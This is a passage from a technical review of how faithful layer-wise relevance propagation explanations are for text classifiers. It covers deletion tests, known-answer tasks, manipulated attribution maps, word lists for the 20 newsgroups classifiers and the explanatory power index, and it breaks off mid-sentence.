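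Some researchers also use deletion to choose the propagation rules, as Montavon and colleagues advise. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applies LRP to networks trained on gene activity and selects the rules for each architecture by masking genes in order of relevance.

### Unnatural texts and dependent words

Deleting fifty words from a hundred-word post leaves text that nobody would write. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, object that the broken syntax of such inputs may introduce artefacts. The score may fall because the text is odd, regardless of what the deleted words contributed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the same weakness in attribution methods that alter the input, because they require a model to extrapolate to inputs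 unlike real ones.

Random deletion also breaks the text, so the oddness of the altered texts alone doesn't explain why accuracy falls faster when words are deleted in order of LRP relevance, although removing nouns may disrupt a text more than removing articles. Deleted words are replaced with zero vectors, which the newsgroup network had already processed during training because words missing from word2vec have them too. Arras, Osman and colleagues got similar results on film reviews whether they replaced a word with a zero vector or removed it from the text.

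Dependence between words is harder to deal with. Deleting "no" from "no stars" removes the contribution of "no" and also changes what "stars" contributes. Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, therefore removed features inside the network instead of words. Their convolutional network classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They summed the relevance of each embedding dimension over a whole review and set the most relevant dimensions to zero. The table shows the accuracy after they removed 150 dimensions.

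| Order of removal | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 92.7% | 92.4% |
| Signed slopes | 96.4% | 98.1% |
| LRP | 2.1% | 95.7% |

LRP found the dimensions that mattered for positive reviews, but it did worse than random removal on negative reviews. One possible reason is that the network predicts "negative" by default when it has little evidence for either class. Accuracy on negative reviews would then stay high whichever evidence was removed. The experiment also replaces one kind of unnatural input with another, because zeroing a dimension alters every word of the review at once. Finally, it tests the relevance of dimensions, while the newsgroup comparison depends on the relevance of words.

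Masking is still a common measure despite these problems. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses it to check whether the highest-scoring words are enough to reproduce a prediction and whether all the words that indicate the class have high scores.

### Tests with a known answer

Deletion tests provide no independent record of which words the network used. Arras, Osman and colleagues avoided this problem with a toy arithmetic task. They trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence. Each step has two slots. The two numbers to be added or subtracted appear in the first slot at two random steps, and irrelevant numbers fill the second slot at all other steps. An accurate explanation should assign all the relevance to the two numbers used in the calculation, and each one's relevance should vary with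 its value.

LRP, gradient times input and occlusion were all nearly perfect for addition. Occlusion sets one input to zero and takes the change in the output as that input's relevance, so it amounts to deleting a single word. For subtraction, the relevance should have a correlation of 1 with the first number and −1 with the second. The results are averages over 50 LSTMs.

| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Relevance on the two numbers |
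|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| LRP, equal split | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% |

Occlusion probably failed because the LSTMs had always received two numbers in training and behaved erratically when one was missing. Deleting inputs can therefore give a wrong picture of what a network uses, even on a trivial task, and an accurate explanation could do badly in a deletion test for the same reason. Arras, Osman and colleagues regard the toy task as a minimum requirement for trusting a method on real text, though a method that passes may still go wrong there.

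Poerner and colleagues designed a test on real text that leaves sentences whole. They shuffled the sentences of the newsgroup test posts, joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents and had a network classify each hybrid. An explanation method scores a hit if the word it rates most relevant to the predicted class comes from a post in that class. They discarded the 14 to 20% of hybrids whose predicted class matched none of the ten sentences.

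LRP scored a hit in 89% of cases on a convolutional network with five-word filters, compared with 21% for a randomly chosen word. Gradient times input also reached 89%. The length of the slope vector, which ranks words exactly as sensitivity analysis does, reached 79%. Across five types of network, LRP stayed between 79% and 89%, but the slope length fell to 25% on an LSTM, barely above chance. Fitting a linear model to the network's outputs on 3,000 random snippets of each document worked as well as LRP or slightly better.

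Even a perfect explanation might not reach 100% in this test. A sentence from a medical post may contain nothing medical, and the network may find its best evidence for medicine in a sentence from another group. Poerner and colleagues therefore use the percentages only to compare methods. The test also uses only one word per document, so it does not evaluate the rest of the ranking.

In another test, recurrent networks predicted whether the next verb in an unaltered sentence would be singular or plural. When the prediction was right, LRP gave the subject the highest relevance in 86 to 91% of cases. Always choosing the word directly before the verb would have found the subject in about 67%.

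Human judgement is a poor substitute for such tests. In the newsgroup collection, 11 of the 13 occurrences of the surname "Kolstad" are in posts about electronics, so a network can easily learn to treat the name as evidence for that group. Poerner and colleagues show a post in which LRP marks "Kolstad" as relevant and a human annotator does not. If the network does use the name, LRP's marking is accurate even though it disagrees with the annotator's.

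### Rules that discard information from later layers

The readout and the layers just before it largely determine which class the classifier predicts, so replacing their weights with random numbers should change the explanation. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that the explanation hardly changes under several common propagation rules.

Their argument concerns rules that pass on only positive contributions, such as the rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$. Under these rules, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons in the layer below in fixed positive proportions. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second passes them 40% and 60%. The table follows one unit of relevance down through three such layers and gives the share that ends up at the first neuron.

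| Layers passed | Starting at the first neuron | Starting at the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.520 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 |

The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.027, so the starting point soon makes almost no difference. Each layer multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The lower layers therefore fix the pattern of the relevance map, and the top layers can only scale it.

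They confirmed this on image networks, using 200 images. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the explanations for the two classes were almost identical. The rule with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ had the same defect, even though it produces negative relevance. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers another account, in which such maps represent the input information used in the decision rather than scores for the inputs. On either account, the maps are a poor guide to how much each input contributed to a class score.

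The critique does not apply to the proportional rule, which Arras and colleagues used on text. This rule keeps negative contributions and in such networks is nearly the same as gradient times input, which doesn't converge in this way. Sixt and colleagues tested the rule without a stabiliser and found no convergence, and the small stabiliser used on text should not change that. The newsgroup network also has only two layers of weighted sums, far fewer than the image networks. Using the positive-only rules to explain a deep text classifier could run into the problem, although the experiments cover only images.

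### Leave-one-out in transformers

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines whether LRP can stand in for leave-one-out, a slower method that masks each word in turn and records how far the class score falls. The two methods agree exactly for a linear layer without a constant term. The paper traces their divergence in transformers to two of the rules in AttnLRP, the version of LRP that also sends relevance through the attention weights.

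Splitting relevance equally between the factors of a product makes the explanation depend on the order of calculation, even though the result is the same. For example, in 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, if a program multiplies 2 and 3 first, the 4 gets 12 and the pair gets 12, which is split into 6 and 6. If the program multiplies 3 and 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Leave-one-out gives each factor 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. These values add up to 72 rather than 24, so no method that conserves the score could reproduce them.

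You et al. also built two small attention networks without softmax that had the same weights and computed the same function in different orders. Their AttnLRP relevances had a correlation of only 0.79. In a standard transformer, softmax comes between the multiplications and fixes their order, so this experiment doesn't carry over directly.

They also blame the softmax rule, which relies on the slope of softmax at the current raw scores. Masking a word can change these scores a great deal, so the slope may not predict the effect of masking well.

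Treating the attention weights as fixed numbers avoids the softmax rule. On film-review sentences classified by BERT, this raised the average correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.52. The largest gains came from changing the middle and later layers. On full-length film reviews the correlation rose only from 0.25 to 0.26, possibly because long texts contain more words that carry the same information. Fixed weights also remove the equal split between attention weights and values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of softmax. As a remedy, You and colleagues suggest propagating relevance through larger attention blocks as single units, but haven't tested this.

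Leave-one-out is a doubtful standard. Masking may produce unfamiliar inputs, as occlusion did in the subtraction task, and a word with a synonym elsewhere in the text may seem unimportant. The deletion test by You et al. points to the same problem. They deleted words from most to least relevant and in the reverse order, then measured the gap between the two curves, with a wider gap meaning a better ranking.

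| Ranking of words | Correlation with leave-one-out, sentences | Gap, sentences | Gap, full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Fixed attention weights | 0.52 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On full reviews, the gap for both versions of LRP was more than twice the gap for leave-one-out. On sentences, AttnLRP had the widest gap despite its low correlation. The low correlation therefore shows that methods with a claim to faithfulness can give quite different explanations of the same prediction, but it doesn't prove that AttnLRP is wrong about BERT.

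### Networks altered to change their maps

A developer may also have reasons to make an explanation misleading. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, describe a network that predicts income and whose LRP relevances are high for race and sex. To hide this from a regulator, a developer could train the network further with an added penalty for relevance on these two inputs. When Heo and colleagues did this, the new explanation looked harmless and the accuracy was essentially the same.

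They used the same method on three large image networks, for example to move relevance from the object to the frame of the picture. Altering the networks to mislead LRP lowered their accuracy by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points. By their measure, shifting relevance to the frame succeeded on 87.5% of images for one network but only 26.6% for another.

What such a network relies on might have changed along with its map. Heo and colleagues checked this by deleting pixels from the images, in a case where they had manipulated a different attribution method, Grad-CAM. Deleting pixels in the order given by the original map affected the original and altered networks almost equally. Deleting them in the order given by the new map affected both networks less than deleting them in random order. In that case, at least, the altered network still relied on much the same pixels, and its map had become wrong.

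Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, achieved a similar effect on text without retraining the classifier. They trained a small second network and added its outputs to those of a BERT sentiment classifier. The second network's output is nearly the same for every class, so it hardly influences the decision, but it reacts very steeply to small changes in the first word. The merged model made the same prediction as the original in 99% of cases. Their attribution method, the absolute value of gradient times input, now ranked the first word highest in 99.5% of sentences, up from 8.3%. They could also hide gender bias in a classifier that labelled each biography as a surgeon's or a physician's.

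Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the actual one, was much less affected. It ranked the first word highest in only 2.8% of sentences, but this rose to 47.8% when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients.

Wang and colleagues did not test LRP, but the versions of LRP for transformers are gradient times input on a slightly altered model, so a similar trick seems possible. Conservation would not prevent it, because large positive and negative relevances can cancel in the sum. Heo and colleagues used LRP with a mixture of rules, including the ones that Sixt and colleagues criticise, so their result doesn't directly show how easily the proportional rule can be made to give misleading scores.

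Nobody manipulated the newsgroup classifiers, and ordinary training does not reward misleading maps. But if two models can agree on nearly every prediction and have completely different maps, as in the experiments, a difference between two maps is no evidence that the models would behave differently on new texts. An auditor who cannot trust the developer should change the suspicious inputs and see whether the predictions change, rather than rely on a map alone.

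### How far the premise holds for each model

For the linear model, the decomposition is exact apart from how the constant is divided among the words, which doesn't affect their order within a document. If "she" has a high relevance for medicine, the word raised the document's score for that class.

There is good evidence that the convolutional network uses the words at the top of its ranking, but the evidence about the rest is weaker. The network might have used a word with zero relevance if another word had not produced a slightly larger maximum. The evidence that it uses the medical terms at the top of its list is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does not use names and pronouns.

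In LSTMs, whether the scores reflect what the classifier uses depends on the rule for dividing relevance between a gate and the signal it multiplies. Only the rule that gives all the relevance to the signal has worked well in tests so far.

For transformers, whether the scores reflect what the classifier uses still depends on the model and the test. In one of the models in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, replacing AttnLRP with another attention rule left the ranking of genes almost unchanged, with correlations of 0.946 and 0.999. But the choice of rule matters a good deal for BERT on film-review sentences, so it is safer to compare the word lists from both versions before drawing strong conclusions from either.

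## Which words the network and the linear model rely on

LRP identifies the top-ranked words well enough to compare the two newsgroup classifiers. The network's published word lists look better than the linear model's, which supports premise 2, that the network's relevance falls on better words. Premise 3, that depth is the reason, is more doubtful, because the classifiers differ in many other ways and depth is probably not the difference that matters most.

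### The coloured post and the word lists

Arras and colleagues gave the three networks and the linear model almost the same text. They removed each post's header (everything before the first blank line) and kept all words made of letters, hyphens, dots and apostrophes, including common ones such as "the". They lowercased the text only for the linear model. They tuned the linear model by cross-validation but stopped tuning the networks once their accuracy was reasonable. The accuracy of all three networks was within half a percentage point of the linear model's.

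Arras and colleagues attribute the tie to the groups' vocabularies, which differ enough for a weighted sum of word counts to separate the groups. If they are right, many different sets of words probably suffice for 80% accuracy, and two classifiers can reach it using different sets.

Their example is a post from the space group that both classifiers sorted correctly. They coloured its words by relevance, once with space and once with medicine as the target class. For medicine, the linear model gave strong positive or negative relevance to "the", "is" and "of", and negative relevance to "sickness", "mental" and "distress". The network gave relevance to fewer words, most of them clearly about a topic. For space, it also gave relevance to "weightlessness", which doesn't occur in the training posts.

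The negative relevance of "sickness" may come mostly from the model's constant, not from the word itself. Each word receives an equal share of the constant, which is usually negative in a model that separates one group from nineteen others. Suppose the constant is −1 and the post has 150 different words, so that each share is about −0.0067. A word that contributed +0.005 would then have a relevance of about −0.002. The colours also don't show how small such numbers are, because Arras and colleagues scaled them to the strongest word in each document.

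Each word list ranks words by their highest relevance to a target class across all test posts. The 2016 preprint lists the top thirty words per class and the journal version the top twenty. These are the network's six highest-ranked words for each of the three published classes.

| Medicine | Space | Computer graphics |
|---|---|---|
| symptoms (7.3) | spacecraft (11.0) | Graphics (6.9) |
| treatments (6.6) | orbit (10.8) | raytracing (6.8) |
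| medication (6.4) | NASA (8.6) | graphics (6.8) |
| osteopathy (6.3) | Mars (7.8) | polygon (6.5) |
| ulcers (6.2) | moon (7.1) | animation (6.3) |
| sciatica (6.0) | orbiting (7.1) | Image (6.2) |

The other words look just as fitting, though some are repeated with different capitalization. The space list contains four such pairs, including "NASA" and "Nasa".

Some words may also seem to fit their topic only because of a meaning they gained later. "SMOS", tenth in the space list, doesn't occur in the training posts. It is a European satellite launched in 2009, but the posts date from 1993. "Modo", in the graphics list, is a modelling program released in 2004. The people who wrote these posts must have meant something else by both words. Their relevance presumably comes from the embeddings, which word2vec learned from much later news articles. A word list without context can therefore make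 the network's choices look more sensible than they are.

Arras and colleagues point out that the linear model's list for medicine includes "she" (20th), and its list for space includes "pat" (7th), "henry" (13th) and "nicho" (20th). They give these as examples of occasional failures. They also compiled lists with sensitivity analysis and saw no difference in quality from the LRP lists, so the contrast between the classifiers doesn't depend on LRP.

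The choice of method matters more within single posts. In 1,165 test posts from the three groups, LRP and sensitivity analysis gave the same most relevant word in 81.9% of cases for the network and 50.9% for the linear model. They gave the same top two words in only 42.6% and 23.1% of cases, respectively.

### Counts, weights and short posts

"She" is on the linear model's list because one post about medicine contains it 18 times. Its relevance adds up all 18 occurrences, whereas the network's lists rank each occurrence separately.

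Sorting by the highest value also means that a word can make the list because of one unusual post. Horn and colleagues instead sum the values over all documents of a class to make their word clouds, where such a word would usually rank much lower.

The linear model's relevances also tend to be larger in short posts. Because Arras and colleagues scaled every post's input vector to length 1, a word in a post of $D$ different, equally weighted words has the value $1/\sqrt{D}$, which is 0.1 for a hundred words and 0.5 for four. The name "henry" at the end of a two-line reply could therefore rank above words that typically occur in long articles. The network's filters give the same result for a phrase in a short post as in a long one.

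"The" and "is" have high relevance partly because the formula for word rarity never gives a value below one, as Arras and colleagues note. Horn and colleagues used $\log(N/n_w)$, which is zero for a word that occurs in every document. Suppose "the" occurs in 90% of the training posts and "orbit" in 300 of them, and that a post contains "the" ten times and "orbit" once. Before rescaling, the first formula gives "the" a value of about 11 and "orbit" 4.6, while the second gives about 1 and 3.6. Training could compensate by giving "the" a larger weight, but an SVM penalises large weights.

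Other common settings would also have helped. A tutorial for the widely used software library scikit-learn, *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, trains linear models on newsgroup posts after dropping common English words and replacing each count $n$ with $1+\log n$. The first step would remove "she", and even if the word stayed, the second would reduce its count from 18 to 3.9. The linear model's explanations therefore contain pronouns and articles mostly because of how Arras and colleagues prepared its input, not because a linear model has to use them.

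### Names in signatures and quotations

The names have a different origin, as they occur mostly in the space group. "Pat" occurs in 16 of the twenty groups, but 54.1% of its occurrences in the training posts are in the space group. The same group accounts for 79.1% of the 201 occurrences of "henry". All nine training posts that contain "nicho" are about space, and because the word occurs in so few posts, it also has a high rarity factor.

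These are probably the names of regular contributors. Arras and colleagues removed the headers but don't describe removing signatures or quotations, so names in the body of a post could remain. In *Re: How many read sci.space?* (Borden, 1993), a post from the space group, Borden replies to somebody called Pat. Without the header, Pat's name still occurs once in the line that introduces the quotation, once at the end of the quoted text and twice in Borden's reply. A classifier can therefore recognise the group by Pat's name in a post that Pat didn't write. The line that introduces the quotation also includes Pat's e-mail address, whose server name, "access.digex.com", would probably count as a word under the study's rules.

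The scikit-learn tutorial shows how much a linear model can depend on such traces. It trains a linear classifier on four newsgroups, first on the full posts and then on posts without headers, signatures and quotations. The table lists the five words with the largest average effect for two of the groups.

| Group | Full posts | Stripped posts |
|---|---|---|
| Atheism | keith, god, atheists, people, caltech | don, people, say, religion, post |
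| Space | space, nasa, orbit, moon, access | space, like, nasa, orbit, launch |

"Keith" and "caltech" come from the address of one contributor, Keith Allan Schneider, whom other people quoted. "Access" may well come from Pat's address. According to the tutorial, the results on full posts were over-optimistic. Stripping the posts removed the names from the linear model's word list, but "don", "say" and "like" replaced some of them, so cleaner data alone doesn't limit the list to topic words. The newsgroup study removed only the headers, so its data falls between the full and stripped posts.

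A few people wrote much of the collection, which makes such traces more useful to a classifier. In *Standardness Clouds Meaning*, Cech, Wegen and colleagues (2024) counted 8,644 sender addresses. The 293 with at least ten posts, about 3%, account for 34% of all lines. More than 16.5% of the lines are quotations. Cech and colleagues also judge the labels imprecise and conclude that high accuracy on this collection doesn't show that a model has learned the categories.

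*Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (2014) reports that scikit-learn's filter misses many signatures in the collection because they don't have the format it looks for. Some of the word groups the paper found in the filtered posts identified single authors perfectly. One such author, Gordon Banks, always added the same quotation about skepticism being "the chastity of the intellect".

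This signature consists of ordinary words, so a network with word embeddings could learn it too. Networks can also learn names, such as the surname "Kolstad" in the work of Poerner and colleagues. The absence of contributors' names from the published lists for Arras and colleagues' network is therefore a real difference from the linear model, at least for these three groups, and it needs an explanation.

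Using such names can help test accuracy, because Henry's name remains good evidence if he keeps posting about space during the test period. Another guide to the same collection, scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, warns that many classifiers score very well on it but can't generalise to documents from another period. The fake-news corpus that *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* examined has a similar problem, since the name of the news agency Reuters occurs in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.

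### Embeddings, max-pooling and unknown words

The embeddings are the most likely reason the network favours topic words. Word2vec had learned them from about 100 billion words of Google News before the network was trained on the newsgroup posts. "Symptoms", "sciatica" and "hypertension" already had related embeddings, so training on posts with one of these words could help the network classify posts with the others. The linear model had to learn about each word from the training posts alone.

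Embeddings also make it harder to single out one name. If two words have the embeddings $u$ and $v$, the results of a one-word filter $f$ for them can differ by no more than

$$\bigl|\max(0,\langle f,u\rangle+b)-\max(0,\langle f,v\rangle+b)\bigr|\le\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert u-v\rVert .$$

First names have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences. A filter needs large weights to respond strongly to "Henry" but not to "Peter", and Arras and colleagues penalised large weights in training. A filter that responds to all first names is of little use for recognising the space group, since people sign their posts in every group. This is an inference from the design that nobody has tested on these networks. The same limit applies to the weight vector of a linear model on fixed embeddings, so depth gives the network no advantage in this respect.

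Max-pooling explains other parts of the pattern. "The" occurs in almost every post, so a filter that responds to it has nearly the same maximum everywhere, which does little to identify the group. The linear model can use the word's count, which varies with a post's length and style. Max-pooling also ignores repetition, so in a network with one-word filters the 18 occurrences of "she" count as one.

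Max-pooling alone doesn't ensure that relevance falls on only a few words. The network has 800 filters and reads at most 400 words of a post, so every word could receive some relevance. Relevance becomes concentrated only if many filters have their maximum at the same few words, or if many maxima hardly affect the score. The concentration therefore depends partly on the method and partly on what the network has learned.

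Words outside the embedding vocabulary are another possible cause. They all have the same input vector, so the network cannot distinguish one unusual user name from another or from a spelling mistake. Server names such as "access.digex.com" are probably among these unknown words, and "nicho" may be too. The linear model has a separate weight for each of these words that occurs in the training data.

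The public word2vec vocabulary also lacks the common words "a", "and", "of" and "to". Arras and colleagues criticised the linear model for, among other things, using "of". Their network could hardly have used that word, so its apparent advantage here is a side effect of how other people prepared the embeddings.

### A linear model on averaged embeddings

Finding out which of these causes matters would require changing them one at a time. This is possible because max-pooling also makes sense for a model based on word counts. If each word is a list of zeros with a single one in its own place, adding the lists gives word counts, and taking the maximum at each place shows which words are present. Varying the two causes separately gives four combinations, and the newsgroup study compares two that differ in both respects.

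| Input | Sum or average over the text | Maximum over the text |
|---|---|---|
| One value per vocabulary word | Word counts (the study's linear model) | Presence or absence of each word |
| Word embeddings | Averaged embeddings | Largest filter results (the study's networks) |

A linear model on averaged embeddings would be the most useful addition. For a text of $L$ words with embeddings $u_1,\dots,u_L$, its score is

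$$s_c=\Bigl\langle w_c,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}u_t\Bigr\rangle+b_c=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\frac{\langle w_c,u_t\rangle+b_c}{L}.$$

Each term of the last sum is the relevance of one word position. The model has no filters or hidden layers, and the decomposition is as exact as for the model on word counts. "Weightlessness" would get relevance even if it never occurred in the training data, and "doctor" and "physician" would get similar relevance.

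If this model's lists also consisted of topic words, the embeddings would be enough to explain the network's advantage. If the lists still contained no names but included "the" and "is" again, max-pooling would be the likely reason the network relies so little on common words. The network's layers would explain its advantage only if its lists were still clearly better after both changes. Arras and colleagues averaged word2vec embeddings, but only as a baseline for their document vectors and the explanatory power index, not as input to a classifier whose words they could list.

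Models of this kind were well known at the time. FastText, which Facebook researchers released in 2016, averages word embeddings and applies a linear classifier. It was often about as accurate as much deeper networks on standard collections, even though it learns its embeddings only from the labelled texts. In 2018, Shen and colleagues compared averaged and max-pooled embeddings with convolutional and recurrent networks and found that the simple models did as well or better in most tests. These results cast doubt on whether topic classification needs a deep network. But they concern only accuracy, and the newsgroup study shows that equally accurate models can rely on different words.

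### Other tasks and newer models

Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, compared the important words of four models: a linear SVM, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), an LSTM with attention, and BERT. The models classified restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, sentences from film reviews, and hotel reviews that were either genuine or invented. BERT was the most accurate on all three tasks, with 95.5% on Yelp against 92.3% for the SVM and 88.8% for XGBoost.

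Researchers listed each model's most important words for each text, up to ten, and measured how much two models' lists overlapped. They ranked words by a quantity built into each model, such as the size of the SVM's weights or the attention in the neural networks, and also with two general methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a small linear model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. With every method, the SVM and XGBoost agreed more with each other than with the neural networks. On film-review sentences, when the lists had only one or two words, the built-in rankings of XGBoost and the LSTM overlapped less than random lists would.

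XGBoost is a nonlinear model that can make the effect of one word depend on another, yet it ends up closer to the SVM than to the neural networks. XGBoost and the SVM both use a bag-of-words input, which suggests that the difference between the older and the neural models comes more from the input than from linearity. This evidence is only indirect, since the neural networks differ from XGBoost in many other ways.

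Lai and colleagues print the ten-word lists for one Yelp review of a burrito restaurant. The table shows how many words two models' lists share.

| Models | Built-in ranking | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| SVM and XGBoost | 6 | 7 |
| SVM and LSTM | 5 | 6 |
| SVM and BERT | 1 | 3 |
| LSTM and BERT | 5 | 4 |

BERT's two lists share only the word "enough", so for this review the choice of method matters as much as the choice between BERT and the SVM. BERT's lists also contain insignificant words, including a full stop, "me" and "i" in the built-in list and "to" and "and" in the LIME list. The SVM's built-in list includes "can" and "even", but also "fresh" and "favorite". These lists don't show the clear contrast found in the newsgroup lists, though one review is weak evidence and attention is a disputed measure of importance.

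Over whole test sets, different models' word rankings looked more alike with LIME than with the built-in methods. Models generally agreed less about which words mattered when texts were longer. They did not consistently agree more when they predicted the same label, and on the invented hotel reviews they agreed less. Two classifiers can therefore choose the same label for different reasons, as the newsgroup study also found.

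Disagreement between attribution methods remains large for newer transformers. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) measured it with the Jaccard index, the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The SHAP and LIME lists for the same model had an average index of 0.31, which would mean about five shared words if each list had ten. The values for three individual abstracts were 0.136, 0.200 and 0.529. If two models' lists came from different methods, a difference of this size could arise from the methods alone. Arras and colleagues reduced this problem by using LRP for both classifiers.

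The words a linear model relies on to classify sentiment can look sensible. In *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (2026), words such as "good", "better" and "excellent" push an SVM on weighted word counts towards a positive prediction, and words such as "boring" and "bad" push it towards a negative one. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) uses a linear model's word contributions as a reference for checking large language models' explanations. It calculates each contribution by multiplying the word's weighted count by its coefficient, which is the LRP rule for a linear model without the constant.

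## Document vectors built from relevance and the explanatory power index

Arras and colleagues support their judgement of the word lists with a number, the explanatory power index (EPI). To compute it, they use a classifier's relevance scores to turn each post into a vector, then measure how well a separate classifier can sort these vectors by topic. The best network has an EPI of 0.8076, and the linear model has 0.7978.

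### From word relevance to a document vector

Arras and colleagues call the vectors document summary vectors and build them in two ways. The word-level form multiplies each word's embedding by the word's relevance and adds up the results:

$$d=\sum_t R_t\,u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the embedding of the word at position $t$, and $R_t$ is its relevance. A word with zero relevance adds nothing to the sum, and a word with negative relevance has a multiple of its embedding subtracted.

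The element-wise form instead multiplies each of the 300 numbers $u_{t,i}$ in an embedding by its own relevance $R_{t,i}$:

$$d_i=\sum_t R_{t,i}\,u_{t,i}.$$

The element-wise form is meant to help with words that have several meanings. The embedding of "apple" has to cover both the fruit and the computer maker, and this form can emphasise the part that mattered for a post about computers.

In the small network used earlier to explain LRP, "orbit" had a relevance of 3.0 and "the" had −0.5. Multiplying each word's embedding by its relevance and adding the results gives the word-level vector 3.0 × (1, 0) − 0.5 × (0.2, 0.4) = (2.9, −0.2). Multiplying each number in the embeddings by its own relevance before adding gives the element-wise vector (3.0 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2, 0 × 0 − 0.6 × 0.4) = (3.02, −0.24).

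The linear model has no embeddings, so its document summary vector has 70,631 entries, one for each word. An entry is the word's relevance if the word appears in the post and zero otherwise. Both formulas give this vector if we represent each word as a list with a one in that word's position and zeros elsewhere.

Arras and colleagues first built such vectors in 2016 and used them only to map the test posts in two dimensions. The element-wise LRP vectors formed the clearest groups by topic. The later study also mapped the linear model's vectors, which partly formed a cross shape.

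### Sorting the vectors by their neighbours

Arras and colleagues used an outside classifier because deletion curves cannot show which of the two models has the better explanations, and they wanted a measure that depends only on the relevances. They consider a model more explainable if its relevances are more helpful for a related task, here sorting the vectors by topic.

They classified the vectors with $K$-nearest neighbours, which gives a vector the most common label among the $K$ vectors closest to it. It has no weights to train, which is an advantage here. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, warn that a flexible outside learner can recover information that an explanation doesn't contain, so the learner's accuracy reflects its own abilities as well as the explanation.

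Arras and colleagues removed 25 test posts that had at most one word, which left 7,507. For each remaining post, they explained the classifier's predicted class, built the document vector and scaled it to length 1. They then split the vectors into two random halves and classified each vector in one half by its $K$ nearest neighbours in the other. They did this ten times, averaged the accuracy for each value of $K$, and reported the highest average as the EPI.

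| Classifier | Test accuracy | EPI, element-wise | EPI, word-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, one-word filters | 0.7979 | 0.8045 | 0.7792 |
| Network, two-word filters | 0.8019 | 0.8076 | 0.7847 |
| Network, three-word filters | 0.7975 | 0.8034 | 0.7793 |
| Linear model (both forms coincide) | 0.8010 | 0.7978 | 0.7978 |

The comparison also included vectors that don't depend on a trained topic classifier. Embeddings weighted by the rarity of each word scored 0.6816, and unweighted embeddings scored 0.6208. In the linear model's space, rarity-weighted word counts scored 0.7592, and vectors recording only which words are present scored 0.6669. The element-wise LRP vectors of all three networks scored significantly higher than the rarity-weighted embeddings, and the linear model's LRP vectors scored significantly higher than the rarity-weighted counts, both at the 0.05 level.

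The best network beat the linear model only at the 0.10 significance level. The difference of 0.0098 is about 37 posts in half of the test set. The journal version calls this "only a slightly superior result", a remark not in Arras and colleagues' preprint. The journal version also says that the network's vectors are much shorter, with 300 numbers instead of 70,631. Shorter vectors are useful for storage and search, but their length comes from the embeddings, since a plain average of embeddings also has 300 numbers.

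### A ranking that depends on the formula

With word-level vectors, the linear model leads the best network by 0.0131, or about 49 posts, which is more than the network's lead with element-wise vectors. The definition of explanatory power does not determine which form of vector is right.

However, the word-level form is closer to what a person sees. The coloured posts and word lists show one relevance per word, not the 300 separate relevances behind it. If the EPI is meant to support the claim that the network is easier for people to understand, the word-level results are more appropriate, and they count against that claim.

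The formula can also matter more than the attribution method. Element-wise vectors built with sensitivity analysis give the two-word network an EPI of 0.7993, compared with 0.7978 for the linear model. The network scores higher even though the linear model's relevances account almost exactly for its score, and sensitivity analysis did clearly worse than LRP in the deletion tests. A higher EPI is therefore not evidence that an explanation is more faithful.

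Filter width has little effect on the index. The three networks' element-wise scores lie within 0.0042 of each other, about one standard deviation across the random splits. Word order, which one-word filters cannot use, therefore contributes little to the index. The wider filters may still respond to word pairs, and Arras and colleagues see weak evidence of this in their deletion tests.

Selection may also explain some of the network's lead. The significance test compares the best of twelve network results (from three networks, two attribution methods and two formulas) with the better of only two linear results. Arras and colleagues don't mention correcting for this.

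### The predicted class inside the vector

A document summary vector depends on both the text and the class LRP explains. Suppose the small network has a second class with readout weights of −1.5 and 0.5. This class scores −2.5 and the first class scores 2.5, so the network predicts the first. Explaining the second class instead would reverse the sign of every relevance. The word-level vector for the same text would change from (2.9, −0.2) to (−2.9, 0.2) and point in the opposite direction.

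Since the EPI always explains the predicted class, posts with the same prediction tend to have similar vectors partly because of the prediction itself. This effect may be stronger in the element-wise form. LRP on this network is nearly the same as gradient times input, so with $g_{t,i}$ for the slope of the class score, the element-wise vector is roughly

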